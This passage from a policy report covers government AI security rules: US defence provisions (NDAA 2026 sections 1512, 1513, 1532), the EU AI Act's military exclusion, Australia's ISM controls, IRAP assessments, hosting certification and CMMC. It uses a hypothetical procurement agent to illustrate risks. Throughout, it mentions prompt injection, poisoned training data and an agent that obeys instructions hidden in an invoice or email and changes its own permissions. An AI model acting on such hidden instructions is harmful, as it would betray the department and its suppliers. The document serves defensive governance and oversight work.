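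In January 2022, a presidential memorandum known as NSM-8 authorised the National Security Agency to issue binding directives for national security systems, modelled on those for civilian agencies. Having separate directives allows stricter rules for national security systems, but it also means that a new civilian rule on AI may not cover the systems where a failure could do the most harm.

### Section 1512 and the defence department

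In Section 1512 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Congress ordered the defence secretary to develop and implement, within 180 days, a department-wide policy on the cyber security and governance of AI and machine learning systems. The policy must address threats including prompt injection, model tampering, theft of models by querying them, and supply chain attacks. It must also cover testing, monitoring, and security throughout a system's life.

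President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025, so the deadline fell on 16 June 2026. Whether the department issued the policy by then is unconfirmed.

Section 1512 requires the secretary to produce a policy, but it gives a technician at an air base nothing to comply with. The technician's duty begins when the department issues the policy and specifies which permissions an agent may have, or refers to a control that does. If the policy were late, the secretary would be in breach of the deadline, and AI systems would still have no extra safeguards. Congress could respond by holding hearings or withholding money, but the section has no automatic penalty.

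The statute is also far less detailed than the ISM's controls on agents. Congress named prompt injection as a threat but left the department to decide how to address it. This was sensible, since nobody has a complete technical remedy to write into law. Section 1513 separately covers the security that AI contractors must provide.

### The European exclusion

The European Union's AI Act applies directly as law in every member state and requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cyber security. But Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company.

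The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. A targeting system built only for an army falls outside the act, but if the police later use it for ordinary law enforcement, the act covers it. A purchasing agent sold to both shops and a defence ministry would not be excluded merely because one customer is military, although the act's duties for high-risk systems probably wouldn't cover such an ordinary tool.

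The exclusion exists mainly because member states remain responsible for their own national security. They can impose stricter rules on their armies and intelligence services than the act imposes on banks. They can also impose no rules, which outsiders would find hard to detect.

### Tailoring, risk acceptance and waivers

A control that a department must apply can still end up missing from its system, with official approval. Three procedures allow this:

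- *Tailoring* adapts the controls to the system, usually before anyone builds it. An owner might leave out a control on mobile phones because no phone can connect.
- *Risk acceptance* usually comes after the assessment, when the authorising officer lets the system run despite a missing or weak safeguard.
- A *waiver* releases someone from a rule that would otherwise apply. It normally comes from the body that made the rule or from an official whom the rule empowers to grant it.

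FIPS 200 states that FISMA has no provision for waiving mandatory standards of this kind. A US agency therefore can't get permission to ignore FIPS 200, but FIPS 200 lets it tailor the baseline, so it can comply without using every control in the original set.

A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to follow minimum risk practices for "high-impact" AI, but it allows waivers. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after explaining in writing why following it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must track its waivers and report them to the budget office, so someone who didn't grant an exception can see it. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems.

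Even Australia's ban on TikTok had exceptions. When the government announced it in 2023, the attorney-general said entities could seek exemptions case by case, with suitable protections. Police investigating a crime on TikTok may need to open the app, and a ban without exceptions would hinder their investigation even though it protected their phones.

The same reasoning applies to AI controls. ISM-2112 calls for disabling direct access to external public data for AI applications that process classified data. But an analyst's AI tool might need a current public list of companies under sanctions. The department could preserve the purpose of the control by importing a copy each morning, but that might be too slow during a crisis. An authorising officer who knows the mission can weigh the risk of leaking a query against the risk of missing a sanction, which the directorate could not have done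 for this case when it wrote the control.

Money is another reason to allow exceptions. "You don't have the time, the money or the effort" to secure all data, Nigel Phair, a former head of the Australian Federal Police's high-tech crime centre, said in The Queenslander's report. A department that had to meet every control at once might spend as much on a harmless test system as on one holding medical records. Exceptions also encourage honesty. If a system had to be switched off whenever it failed to meet a control, its owner would have a strong reason to interpret the control loosely.

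The case against such freedom is that much of the harm may fall on suppliers, who have no say in the decision. The authorising officer works for the organisation that wants the system and may find it awkward to refuse a project the head of procurement has already announced.

Sharing a system complicates the decision further. If five departments used the purchasing agent, the Australian Signals Directorate's framework would allow them to appoint one authorising officer by formal agreement, or to have several officers decide jointly. A single officer is quicker, but might accept a risk that is small for their own department but serious for another with more sensitive contracts. A joint decision gives each department a say, but also lets the most cautious one delay the rest.

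A short exception with a substitute safeguard is easier to defend. The purchasing agent's vendor might need 30 days to separate permission to draft orders from permission to edit bank details. The security chief could let the agent run during that time if a second officer confirmed every change to a supplier's account by telephone. If the vendor asked for a third extension, the chief should turn the agent off.

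## Certification and independent assessment

The security chief who decides whether the purchasing agent may run relies heavily on other people's findings. The vendor may have checked its own product, an assessor may have tested the cloud service it runs on, and a government body may have certified the company that owns the data centre. None of these is approval to use the agent, though any of them is easily mistaken for it.

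### Four kinds of assurance

| Kind | Who decides | Against what criteria | What the result asserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The organisation responsible for the system | Its own, or ones that a policy sets | The organisation believes it meets the criteria |
| Independent assessment | An outside assessor | A named edition of a catalogue, within an agreed scope | How well the controls worked when the assessor looked |
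| Certification | A body with authority to issue certificates | Published criteria, the same for every applicant | The product, service or organisation met the criteria |
| Authorisation to operate | A senior official of the organisation that uses the system | The harm that organisation is prepared to risk | The official accepts the remaining risk for this use |

These can lead to different conclusions. An assessor might find that an agent keeps poor logs, and the security chief might still authorise it to draft small orders. The chief might also refuse an agent whose vendor holds several certificates, because the department's contracts are too sensitive. Of the four, only authorisation has to take account of what this department will use the agent for.

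Self-assessment is cheap, and the people who do it know the system best, but they also have the most reason to be lenient. Departments' annual PSPF reports are self-assessments. Some schemes, such as the US Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) for defence contractors, accept self-assessment for less sensitive work and use other kinds of assessment for the rest.

### Why an IRAP report is not a certificate

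According to its *Cloud assessment and authorisation FAQ* (2020), the Australian Signals Directorate stopped certifying cloud services on 2 March 2020, retired its list of certified services that July and voided every existing certificate. Since then, government entities have made their own decisions about cloud services, using reports by IRAP assessors.

The Australian Signals Directorate now endorses IRAP assessors but not the systems they assess. Under its *IRAP policy and procedures* (2020, revised June 2026), a company that claims IRAP certification misrepresents the programme and must withdraw the claim. The company may say that it "has completed an IRAP assessment" of a named system against the controls for a particular classification level. It could truthfully say this even if the assessor found serious weaknesses in the system.

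IRAP is neither a certification nor a pass-or-fail exercise, as Microsoft (2026) told customers when it announced new assessments of its Azure and Microsoft 365 services. Other sources use the term less carefully. Cybernion's *What Is the ISM?* (2026), by an endorsed assessor, explains that the manual isn't a certification but later warns that "a certificate against a year old version carries less weight".

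The Australian Signals Directorate's *IRAP Assessment Report Template* (2025) has sections for a system's strengths and weaknesses and for what customers must do themselves. A separate matrix gives the findings for each control. The directorate advises authorising officers to obtain both the report and the matrix, but its publications differ on whether providers must share them. The FAQ, last updated in January 2024, states that cloud providers "must" give their reports to Commonwealth entities that ask, while the 2026 policy only "strongly encourages" vendors to share them with potential government customers.

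Certificates had the advantage that one decision served the whole government. Now 30 departments may each have to read the same long report, and a small agency may have nobody who can understand it. But a certificate for an AI agent would have to leave out most of what determines whether the agent is dangerous. The same product could be safe in a department that lets it draft orders and unsafe in one that lets it pay suppliers.

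### Who the assessors are

An IRAP assessor must be an Australian citizen with a security clearance, at least five years of relevant experience and two recognised professional qualifications. Candidates must also take a course and score at least 80% on its exam. None of the recognised qualifications is specific to AI. The Australian Signals Directorate leaves it to customers to ask whether an assessor is familiar with the type of system being assessed.

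For a cloud service, the provider usually hires the assessor to reassure buyers. The company that sells an AI purchasing agent is therefore the one that should ask whether the assessor knows how to test for prompt injection, although it has the least to gain from a demanding test.

Conflict-of-interest rules address part of this problem. Assessors must submit a declaration at least seven business days before they start, even if they have nothing to declare. They have a conflict if they or a connected business ever helped develop the system or advised on fixing it. The directorate can stop an assessment if it isn't satisfied with the assessor's plan for managing the conflict. But the company under assessment still chooses and pays the assessor.

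The main check on assessors is the directorate's power to inspect their work. It can ask for any report, and assessors may not sign a confidentiality agreement that would prevent this. New assessors must hand over every report they complete. If an assessor's work is inadequate, they agree a plan to correct it, and they may permanently lose the directorate's endorsement if they don't carry it out.

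### What an assessment covers

Suppose the vendor built the purchasing agent on a large cloud provider's platform. The provider's IRAP report covers the platform but not the agent, which is a separate product. The Australian Signals Directorate (2020) accepts that a software company may inherit some controls from the platform it uses, such as the locks on the data centre and the separation between customers' virtual machines. The company can't inherit the provider's security policy as a whole, because its own software and business create risks that the provider's assessor never considered.

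Foreign certificates don't replace an IRAP assessment, since none aligns completely with the ISM. An assessor may reuse the evidence behind them after checking that it is valid and covers the system being assessed. A certificate might, for example, apply only to data centres in certain regions.

The ISM's rules also depend on how the department obtains its AI. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, an AI service may be a managed service, an outsourced cloud service, both or neither, depending on how the organisation deploys it and who manages it. If the department's own staff ran a downloaded model on its own servers, the agent would probably be neither. The department would still assess it before authorising it, but the ISM's controls on regular IRAP assessments of outside providers wouldn't apply.

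### The Hosting Certification Framework

Australia still certifies the companies that host data, which matters for cloud AI. The certification framework covers the ownership, management, operations and supply chains of data centre and other hosting providers, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Hosting Certification Framework Invitation to Consultation* (2025). The department's *Safeguarding Australian Government data* states that sensitive government data, whole-of-government systems and systems rated PROTECTED must use certified hosting.

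Ownership matters because a secure data centre can change hands. GovTech Review's *DTA releases Hosting Certification Framework* reported that the framework launched with two levels of certification, "Assured" and "Strategic". Assured providers are subject to financial penalties or incentives meant to protect the government if their ownership or control changes. Strategic providers let the government set conditions on their ownership and control.

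The Department of Home Affairs' *Policy amendment* made the framework mandatory through the PSPF. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Align to guidelines and standards* goes further and states that "all Commonwealth entities" must comply. The PSPF alone doesn't bind corporate entities, so a corporate entity would need to find out whether another instrument covers it.

Home Affairs is now revising the framework. *Government to strengthen security and governance rules for cloud, data hosting platforms* (Gliddon, 2026) reported in April that the reform centres on a standard Deed of Certification, which sets out a certified provider's obligations. Common terms should make certificates easier to compare. The department's six-week consultation included only providers that were already certified. These providers know the scheme best, but they also have an interest in terms that suit established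 companies.

The Department of Home Affairs says PSPF Release 2026 "enables future reforms" to the framework. The release made the new deed possible but did not complete the change to it, so a department should check the terms of its provider's certificate before relying on the proposed terms.

Cybernion's *IRAP and the Hosting Certification Framework* (2026) explains that a PROTECTED workload in a commercial cloud usually needs both a certified host and an IRAP assessment. For the purchasing agent, the chief could use the hosting certificate to assess who might gain control of the building and the supply chain behind it, but the certificate would not be evidence that the agent ignores hidden instructions in an invoice.

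### The 24-month rule

According to Cybernion, PSPF requirement 0109 is that a cloud service must have had an IRAP assessment within the previous 24 months, against the latest ISM at the time. Cybernion cites the 2024 release of the PSPF. Home Affairs has issued two more since, so the requirement's number and wording need checking against Release 2026.

Official documents support most of the rule. The IRAP policy confirms that the PSPF requires IRAP assessment of cloud services up to SECRET, but it doesn't give the interval. ISM-1570, in the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement guidelines, sets the same 24-month interval and latest-release condition for cloud services that ISM-1793 sets for managed services. An unofficial history of the control, ismcontrol.pages.dev's *ISM-1570*, traces the interval back to July 2020, but the latest-release condition only to December 2024.

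The source of the interval matters because the PSPF binds departments but ISM-1570 alone does not. The Australian Signals Directorate's FAQ is less strict than requirement 0109. According to the FAQ, a report doesn't automatically become invalid after 24 months, and departments are advised to ask the provider whether an older report is still accurate. But the FAQ predates the 2024 PSPF release, so a department shouldn't use it to excuse a lapsed assessment.

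Even a provider that follows the rule exactly can go a long time between assessments. If an assessor examined the purchasing agent's cloud service in May 2026, using the March manual, the next assessment would be due in May 2028. If the directorate keeps to its quarterly schedule, it will have issued eight more releases of the manual by then: three in 2026, four in 2027 and one in March 2028.

The May report could cover the controls from December 2025 on fine-grained permissions, training data and query limits. It would omit these later ones:

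| Release | Control missing from the report | What the chief wouldn't learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | ISM-2112, outside data sources | Whether a web search could reveal classified data |
| June 2026 | ISM-2113, human approval | Whether the agent can place an order by itself |
| June 2026 | ISM-2114, monitoring | Whether anyone would notice 300 orders in a day |
| September 2026 | ISM-2133, agent identity | Whether the agent shares an officer's account |
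| September 2026 | ISM-2134 and 2135, agent register | Whether there are other agents nobody has listed |
| September 2026 | ISM-2156 and 2157, permissions | Whether a clerk can use the agent to see forbidden records |
| September 2026 | ISM-2158, untrusted content | Whether an email can change the agent's permissions |
| September 2026 | ISM-2159, logs | Whether investigators could reconstruct an attack |

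The department can close some of these gaps itself, for example by keeping its own register of agents. It can't rebuild the provider's software to stop emails from changing permissions, so for ISM-2158 it needs the provider's cooperation and someone able to test the result.

The delay also affects the government's cloud services as a group. If providers' assessments were spread evenly across the two-year cycle and none were reassessed early, only one service in eight would have been assessed against the September controls by December 2026, and half by September 2027. A department may not know which of its services have been assessed against them. ISM-1638 requires its register of cloud services to record when each service's next assessment is due, but not which ISM release was used in the last one.

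The Australian Signals Directorate partly addresses changes to the manual during an assessment. It says assessors should take the changes into account or note in the report where newer guidance would have altered their findings. Once the report is finished, the provider writes addendums about changes and sends them to customers. These are useful, but they are the provider's own assessment, so the chief may be reading material that is only partly independent.

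Halving the interval to 12 months would roughly double the number of assessments, and most of the extra work would be reassessing controls that hadn't changed. A supplementary assessment of only the new AI controls would take less work. The ISM already recommends that repeat assessments focus on new services and on changes to the manual or the system, so assessors wouldn't need a new method.

### When an AI feature should trigger reassessment

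A new ISM release doesn't cancel an existing authorisation, but a change to the product may call for an earlier assessment. Cybernion, which sells IRAP assessments, argues that adding any AI capability to an assessed system is a material change and therefore requires reassessment. Its *Maintaining IRAP posture between assessments* gives narrower advice, recommending reassessment for a new service, a new outside company that handles the data, or a change in access control that shifts responsibilities. For minor features that don't change the security architecture, it suggests recording the change without reassessment.

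The directorate's FAQ is less definite than either, saying that departments and providers may seek a supplementary assessment when a department wants to use an unassessed service or when significant changes have made the report inaccurate. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Cyber and security* advises agencies buying under one group of government-wide agreements to track which specific products have had an IRAP assessment. This matters for AI because a vendor can quickly add an assistant to an existing product without changing the product's name.

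A sensible test is whether the old report still describes where data goes, what the software can do on its own, and whose content can influence it. For example, the department's email service might add a button that summarises messages, using a model on servers the assessor has already examined. A hostile email could distort a summary, so someone should test for that, but an addendum to the report may be enough if the feature can only show text to the reader. If the summaries come from another company's model, the department's email goes somewhere new, and an independent assessor should examine the arrangement before anyone turns the feature on.

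The case is even clearer if the assistant can send replies or draft orders, because it then combines untrusted content with the ability to act, which the original assessor had no reason to consider. The department should keep the feature off until an assessor has tested it, even if the next regular assessment is only a few months away.

### A British code and a Singaporean mark

Britain pursued testable criteria through the standards body ETSI, which based EN 304 223 on the British AI security code. ETSI has also worked on conformance tests, which give assessors a common way to decide whether an organisation meets the standard. Both the code and the standard are voluntary.

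Some of its provisions suit such tests much better than others. An assessor can easily check whether a company's security training includes AI, but the provision that developers design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks is as hard to test as ISM-2158.

The meaning of a test result also depends on who ran the test and who judged the result. If a vendor tests its own agent, that is a self-assessment. If it pays an outside laboratory to run the same tests, that is an independent assessment. For certification, a body with the authority to issue certificates must examine the results and make the decision in its own name. A department that reads "conforms to EN 304 223" in a brochure should therefore ask who reached that conclusion.

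Singapore's Cyber Trust mark has always been a certification. Independent bodies appointed by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) assess organisations and award the mark at one of five levels, according to how developed their security is. In 2025 CSA extended the mark to cover AI security, cloud computing and operational technology. The mark is voluntary, but the extension gives companies a commercial reason to improve their AI security.

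The mark covers an organisation, and a well-run company can still sell a badly designed agent. CSA published its addendum on agentic AI in June 2026, after the extension, so a buyer can't assume that a company certified in 2025 has followed that advice. The mark would help the head of procurement shortlist suppliers, but the security chief would still need evidence about the agent itself.

### Auditors before standards

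The largest American AI companies are due to hire outside auditors before the audit criteria are finished. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

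Under International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000, a long-standing accounting standard for audits of matters other than historical accounts, an auditor can't take on the work without suitable criteria. The criteria have to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Without them, the auditor and the company could define "adequate security" however they chose, and two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same company without either being wrong.

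An auditor could still do useful work in January by establishing plain facts, such as whether the safety team exists, who is on it and whether it can delay a release. It could also compare the company's conduct with its published safety policy. If the policy limits access to model weights to 50 named people and the auditor finds 400 accounts with access, that is a serious finding under any future standard. But a clean result would show only that the company follows its own rules, which it may have made easy to follow.

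Hiring early also gives auditors time to learn how the company works, and their experience could improve the standards. But each company risks picking an auditor before it knows what expertise the job needs. A large accounting firm may be good at checking whether managers signed the right forms but have nobody who can judge a test for prompt injection. If the standards later require such tests, the company should have to bring in people who can judge them.

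Standards for a developer's internal controls may not require rigorous model tests, because internal controls are the procedures by which a company manages itself. An auditor could certify that a company tests every model before release and sends the results to a named executive, even if the tests are weak. Such a certificate would give a department using an AI purchasing agent some reason to trust the model's developer, but the department would still need to test the agent.

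Even good standards won't produce strong evidence immediately. Auditors of computer services can report on whether a company's controls are suitably designed as of a single day, or on whether they worked over a period, often six months or more. If a company adopts new controls on 31 January 2027 to meet the standards, an auditor could report on their design in February, but not on six months of operation until August.

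## Security terms in government AI contracts

The company that sells the purchasing agent is not a government department, so the PSPF does not bind it. If the department wants the company to limit its engineers' access or report a break-in, it has to write those duties into the contract and check that the company performs them.

### From the bid to the penalty

American defence contracts have some of the most developed security terms. Suppose the Defense Department hires a company to build and run a purchasing agent that orders aircraft parts. The drawings attached to the orders are controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified information that a law or government policy requires agencies to protect.

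Section 1532 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 bars the Department of Defense from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Excluded companies can't become eligible by improving their security, although the defence secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. Other eligibility rules require certain safeguards to be in place already, so bidders must pay for these safeguards before they know whether they will win.

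The winning company then has to follow the clauses in its contract, many of which come from the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the department's purchasing rules. Clause 252.204-7012 covers the protection of CUI and the reporting of cyber incidents. It takes its safeguards from SP 800-171, NIST's requirements for protecting CUI on computers outside government. The clause normally applies the revision in force when the department invites bids. When NIST replaced the second revision with a third in 2024, the department overrode that rule and kept contractors on the second.

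The contractor may rent its language model from one firm and its servers from another, and the department has no contract with either. Clause 7012 therefore includes a flow-down term, which requires the contractor to put the same clause into subcontracts that involve the protected information. The subcontractor then has the same duty, but only the contractor can enforce it. A small contractor might hesitate to do so when its whole product depends on the subcontractor's model.

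A defence contract can include audit rights, which require the company to give government assessors access to its premises, systems and staff so that they can check its security. Without these rights, the department would have to rely on whatever the company chose to show it.

A company that lies about its security can lose more than the contract. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment, and an employee who exposes the fraud can receive a share of the recovery. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* explains that the Justice Department has used the act against contractors over alleged failures to meet cybersecurity terms, and that inaccurate self-assessments expose them to the same risk. Because the act punishes false statements rather than weak security, a contractor that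 truthfully reports that its AI agent shares an officer's login may lose the work but hasn't committed fraud.

### CMMC and its levels

Security clauses didn't always change what contractors did. Some companies accepted the department's terms without investing enough to understand and meet them, according to the law firm Freshfields in *AI supply chain and security*. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to deal with this by making a checked level of security a condition of award. It has three levels:

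| Level | Information it protects | Requirements | Assessor under the full scheme | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information about a federal contract | 15 | The company, every year | No change |
| 2 | CUI | 110, from SP 800-171 | The company or an accredited outside assessor, every three years | Self-assessment only |
| 3 | CUI in the most sensitive programmes | The same 110, plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years | Not required |

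According to the Department of War's *About CMMC*, a company that assesses itself enters its results in a government database and formally affirms each year that it still complies. It must meet every requirement at Level 1, but at Level 2 it may leave some unmet for up to 180 days if it has a plan to meet them. Its Level 2 status lapses if it misses an annual affirmation.

The first phase of CMMC, which relies on self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025. The second phase, due a year later, would have required contractors that handle CUI to pass an outside assessment at Level 2 to win contracts, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). On 13 July 2026 the department suspended that phase and gave a task force 60 days to review the programme. According to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*,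 programme managers may still require self-assessment at Levels 1 and 2. Clause 7012 also still applies, so contractors' security duties are unchanged, though they face fewer outside assessments. The government can still assess selected companies itself.

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, told a conference in September that the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that over half supported the pause. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) also reports her complaints that the scheme checked companies at a single point in time and did nothing for the machinery on a manufacturer's production line. *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October.

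The pause has critics. The Cyber AB, which accredits CMMC's outside assessors and so has an obvious interest in the matter, told the department that self-assessment was "a failed methodology" and that nothing could replace third-party verification. *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026), by a former chief information officer of the department, also opposes loosening the standard.

Even under the full CMMC scheme, the department would learn little about the purchasing agent, because CMMC protects the government's information on a contractor's computers. A company could meet all 110 requirements at Level 2 and still sell an agent that obeys any instruction it finds in an email. A model developer that never receives controlled unclassified information could avoid Level 2, however valuable its model weights are.

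### What section 1513 orders

Congress addressed this gap in section 1513 of the same 2026 act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The section requires the defence secretary to develop a framework of physical and cyber security practices for the AI the department acquires, and then to make contractors follow it.

The section applies to any AI or machine learning system that the department acquires, and to the components used to develop and deploy it. These include source code, model weights, training data, details of the methods used, and software for testing whether the system is trustworthy. The section covers contractors that develop, deploy, store or host such technology under a contract or other agreement with the department. The company with the aircraft parts agent would therefore be covered even if it never handled a protected drawing.

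The framework must deal with:

- risks to and from the department's workforce, including insiders
- training in AI security
- supply chain risks, such as counterfeit parts and poisoned data
- deliberate tampering with AI systems
- theft or accidental exposure of systems and data
- security management, including continuous monitoring and incident reporting
- an evaluation of commercial products for monitoring AI.

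Section 1513 doesn't mention prompt injection by name, although section 1512, which requires a policy on the department's own AI, does. "Adversarial tampering" might cover it, but a supplier could argue that an email with hidden instructions doesn't tamper with the system itself. The department should settle this in the framework.

Protection must be proportionate to the harm that theft or tampering could do to national security or foreign policy. The most capable systems, which skilled attackers are most likely to want, take priority, and the strictest requirements must protect them to a standard similar to that for a national security system. Where feasible, the department must design these extra requirements to cover all its software, with specific provisions for highly capable AI. It must also consult industry and academia and prepare a plan with milestones, funding and measures of progress.

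Before imposing requirements on contractors, the secretary must consider the costs and benefits to the department, national security and American technological leadership. This includes weighing slower AI development and deployment against the risks that extra security would reduce. Where feasible, the department must also be able to compare competing requirements openly. For example, it might find that storing model weights separately prevents more theft per dollar than another annual audit.

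This test favours suppliers a little in practice. A company can estimate that a safeguard will delay its product by six weeks and cost $2 million, but nobody can say with much confidence how many thefts it would prevent. The test also helps prevent waste, since the section requires the rules to be narrowly tailored to each contractor's task where practicable. A firm that only hosts a finished model should not need the controls designed for the laboratory that trained it.

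The last step makes the framework binding on suppliers. The secretary must amend the DFARS "or take other similar action" to require contractors to follow the framework's practices. The framework must also build on existing schemes, including CMMC, as far as feasible. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) describes both requirements more firmly than the statute does, as an amendment to the DFARS and incorporation into CMMC. The department could comply without amending the DFARS, perhaps by adding a standard term to its AI contracts. Until the department acts, suppliers have no new duty under section 1513.

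### What is in force

Congress required a status update by 16 June 2026 but set no deadline for the framework or the contract clause. By early December no draft clause had appeared, and the department had apparently published neither the framework nor the update, though it may have sent the update to Congress privately. A separate report under section 1512 on the department's AI security practices and gaps was due on 31 August, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

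CMMC is a discouraging precedent. It grew out of a provision in the fiscal 2020 defence act, as Crowell & Moring note. The act became law in December 2019, and CMMC's first phase began almost six years later. At the same pace, section 1513 would reach contracts in late 2031. The department could move faster by reusing what was built for CMMC, but part of that is now suspended.

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains further proposals, drafted by a subcommittee in May 2026. One would set up a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the department. Another would create a framework for approving and deploying AI models quickly. The summary lists no change to section 1513 of the 2026 act. The draft's own "Sec. 1513" is a separate provision about policy on autonomous weapons and other military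 AI. The final act may differ from the draft.

In October, a bipartisan group of senators proposed a bill with new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). If the bill passed in that form, suppliers would have to follow the guidance only if their contracts required it.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What a supplier must do now |
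|---|---|---|
| DFARS clause 7012 | In force | Protect CUI and report incidents, if the contract includes the clause |
| CMMC self-assessment | In force | Assess itself and affirm compliance, if the contract requires it |
| CMMC outside assessment | Suspended | Nothing new |
| Section 1532, banned AI suppliers | Law | Keep banned AI out of what it sells to the department |
| Section 1513, AI security framework and clause | Ordered by law, apparently unpublished | Nothing yet |
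| Section 1533, framework for assessing AI models | Ordered by law, due June 2027 | Nothing yet |
| House proposals for fiscal 2027 | Drafted in May 2026 | Nothing |
| Senate bill on large AI contractors | Drafted by October 2026 | Nothing |

Section 1533 could overlap with section 1513. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), the section 1533 framework must include security requirements for models, as well as performance standards, testing procedures and ethical principles. If two teams write the two sections' security requirements separately, a supplier may face two sets of security terms for one model.

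### Whether buyers know what to ask for

A clause is only useful if the people writing the contract know what they need from the supplier. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the department's software acquisition pathway, its main process for buying custom software. They asked whether the pathway's policies and guidance, as of November 2025, gave a programme office enough direction to plan an AI purchase.

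Two hypothetical systems went through the planning stage. The first combined images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and had to run close to the fighting with unreliable connections. The second was a conventional program that planned fuel-efficient flight routes. Putting both through the same process helped separate problems specific to AI from weaknesses in the process as a whole.

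For each of five planning problems, the researchers rated the guidance "Explicit" if it assigned a clear duty, trigger or required content. It was "Partial" if it was relevant but too general to apply in a repeatable way, and "Absent" if nothing meaningful existed. The results for the targeting system were:

| Planning problem | Rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data and the rights to use it | Partial | No minimum record of where training data came from, how well it was labelled or which version was used |
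| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific advice is in separate guidance that an office could miss |
| Cyber security and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, model weights and software |
| Upkeep after delivery | Partial | No clear point at which falling performance triggers retraining or a new approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | No standard review to confirm that an operator can override the system |

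None of the five problems was rated "Absent" overall. The ordinary guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner. Lugo and Davis conclude that the department has plenty of relevant AI policy but often hasn't turned it into documents that a programme must produce. An office that doesn't know to ask for a record of training data may get only what the contractor chooses to supply. If the targeting system then failed, investigators might be unable to tell whether someone had poisoned the data, altered the model or exploited a bug in the code.

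The researcher with defence acquisition experience did all the coding, so nobody knows whether a second expert would agree with the ratings. The study also looked at documents rather than real contracts, and an experienced office might fill every gap on its own. The "Partial" rating for upkeep may be too high. It relies partly on a White House budget office memorandum, M-25-22, which excludes AI in national security systems, and a targeting system would almost certainly count as one.

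Lugo and Davis recommend a separate route for AI within the pathway. It would require an annex on training data, set triggers for retraining and renewed approval, and keep a record linking each release to the data and weights behind it. These documents would also help the department apply a clause under section 1513, because the contracting officer could use them to decide what to demand and the assessor to decide what to look for.

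### Australia's controls on service providers

The ISM recommends many of the same contract terms, though a department still has to negotiate them. The Australian Signals Directorate's procurement guidelines cover where a provider processes data (ISM-1572), access to the provider's logs (ISM-1573) and prompt incident reporting (ISM-0141), as well as the right to verify compliance and the break clauses described earlier.

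ISM-1794 covers one month's notice of significant changes to a provider's own suppliers. If the purchasing agent's vendor planned to switch to another company's language model, the department would have a month to test the replacement. If the vendor's current model supplier released a new version, the vendor could argue that its supplier arrangements hadn't changed. The department should therefore ask for a contract term requiring notice of model updates.

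The September 2026 release added two controls for when a provider connects to a customer's systems. Under ISM-2124, a provider may connect only if the customer has explicitly approved the remote management tool, the network address and the time. An engineer's stolen password would then be less useful to an attacker connecting from an unknown network or outside approved hours. The directorate warns that these restrictions should supplement, not replace, measures such as multi-factor authentication.

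The time and network address limits in ISM-2124 suit a human engineer better than an AI agent. If the purchasing agent reads the department's mailbox from the vendor's servers, that is arguably access by a service provider. But the agent may need to work at all hours, which makes the time window meaningless, and a cloud provider may change its network addresses often. The department could route the agent through one fixed address and keep the narrow time window for the vendor's staff.

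Under ISM-2125, a department keeps its own log of everything a provider does on the department's systems, in a form the provider can't alter or delete, and analyses it promptly. The log is useful evidence if the two later disagree about who changed a supplier's bank details. It doesn't cover what happens inside the provider's own servers, so for that the department needs the contractual access to logs in ISM-1573.

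### The laboratory behind the service

A contract for the purchasing agent would normally cover the service and the department's data. But the model company may have trained the underlying model a year earlier and kept the weights in its own laboratory. A thief who copied the weights there could study the model for ways to attack the department's agent, and the vendor might not have broken any term of the contract.

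Section 1513 goes a long way towards answering this objection because it expressly includes model weights and training data. But the definitions leave room for argument:

- If the department only pays for access to a model, a company might argue that the department hasn't "acquired" the weights.
- A covered contractor develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under its agreement with the department. A model that the company finished before signing may not count as developed under that agreement.
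- A model company that sells through another contractor has no agreement with the department, so the duty reaches it only if the DFARS clause flows down.
- A more capable model that the company has never offered to the department is outside the section, although a thief might want it most.

Security terms in a government contract may not protect a company's other copies of its model weights. The department often uses the same weights file as other customers, so security improvements made for it could plausibly protect everyone. But the company could instead build a separate, well-protected copy for the government and leave its laboratory's security unchanged, and an attacker would then target the laboratory. To prevent this, the department would have to require protection for every copy of the weights, including those made during training. That would be expensive, and the company might reasonably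 object to one customer setting the rules for its whole business. A government that wanted to protect models it had not bought would probably need direct regulation.

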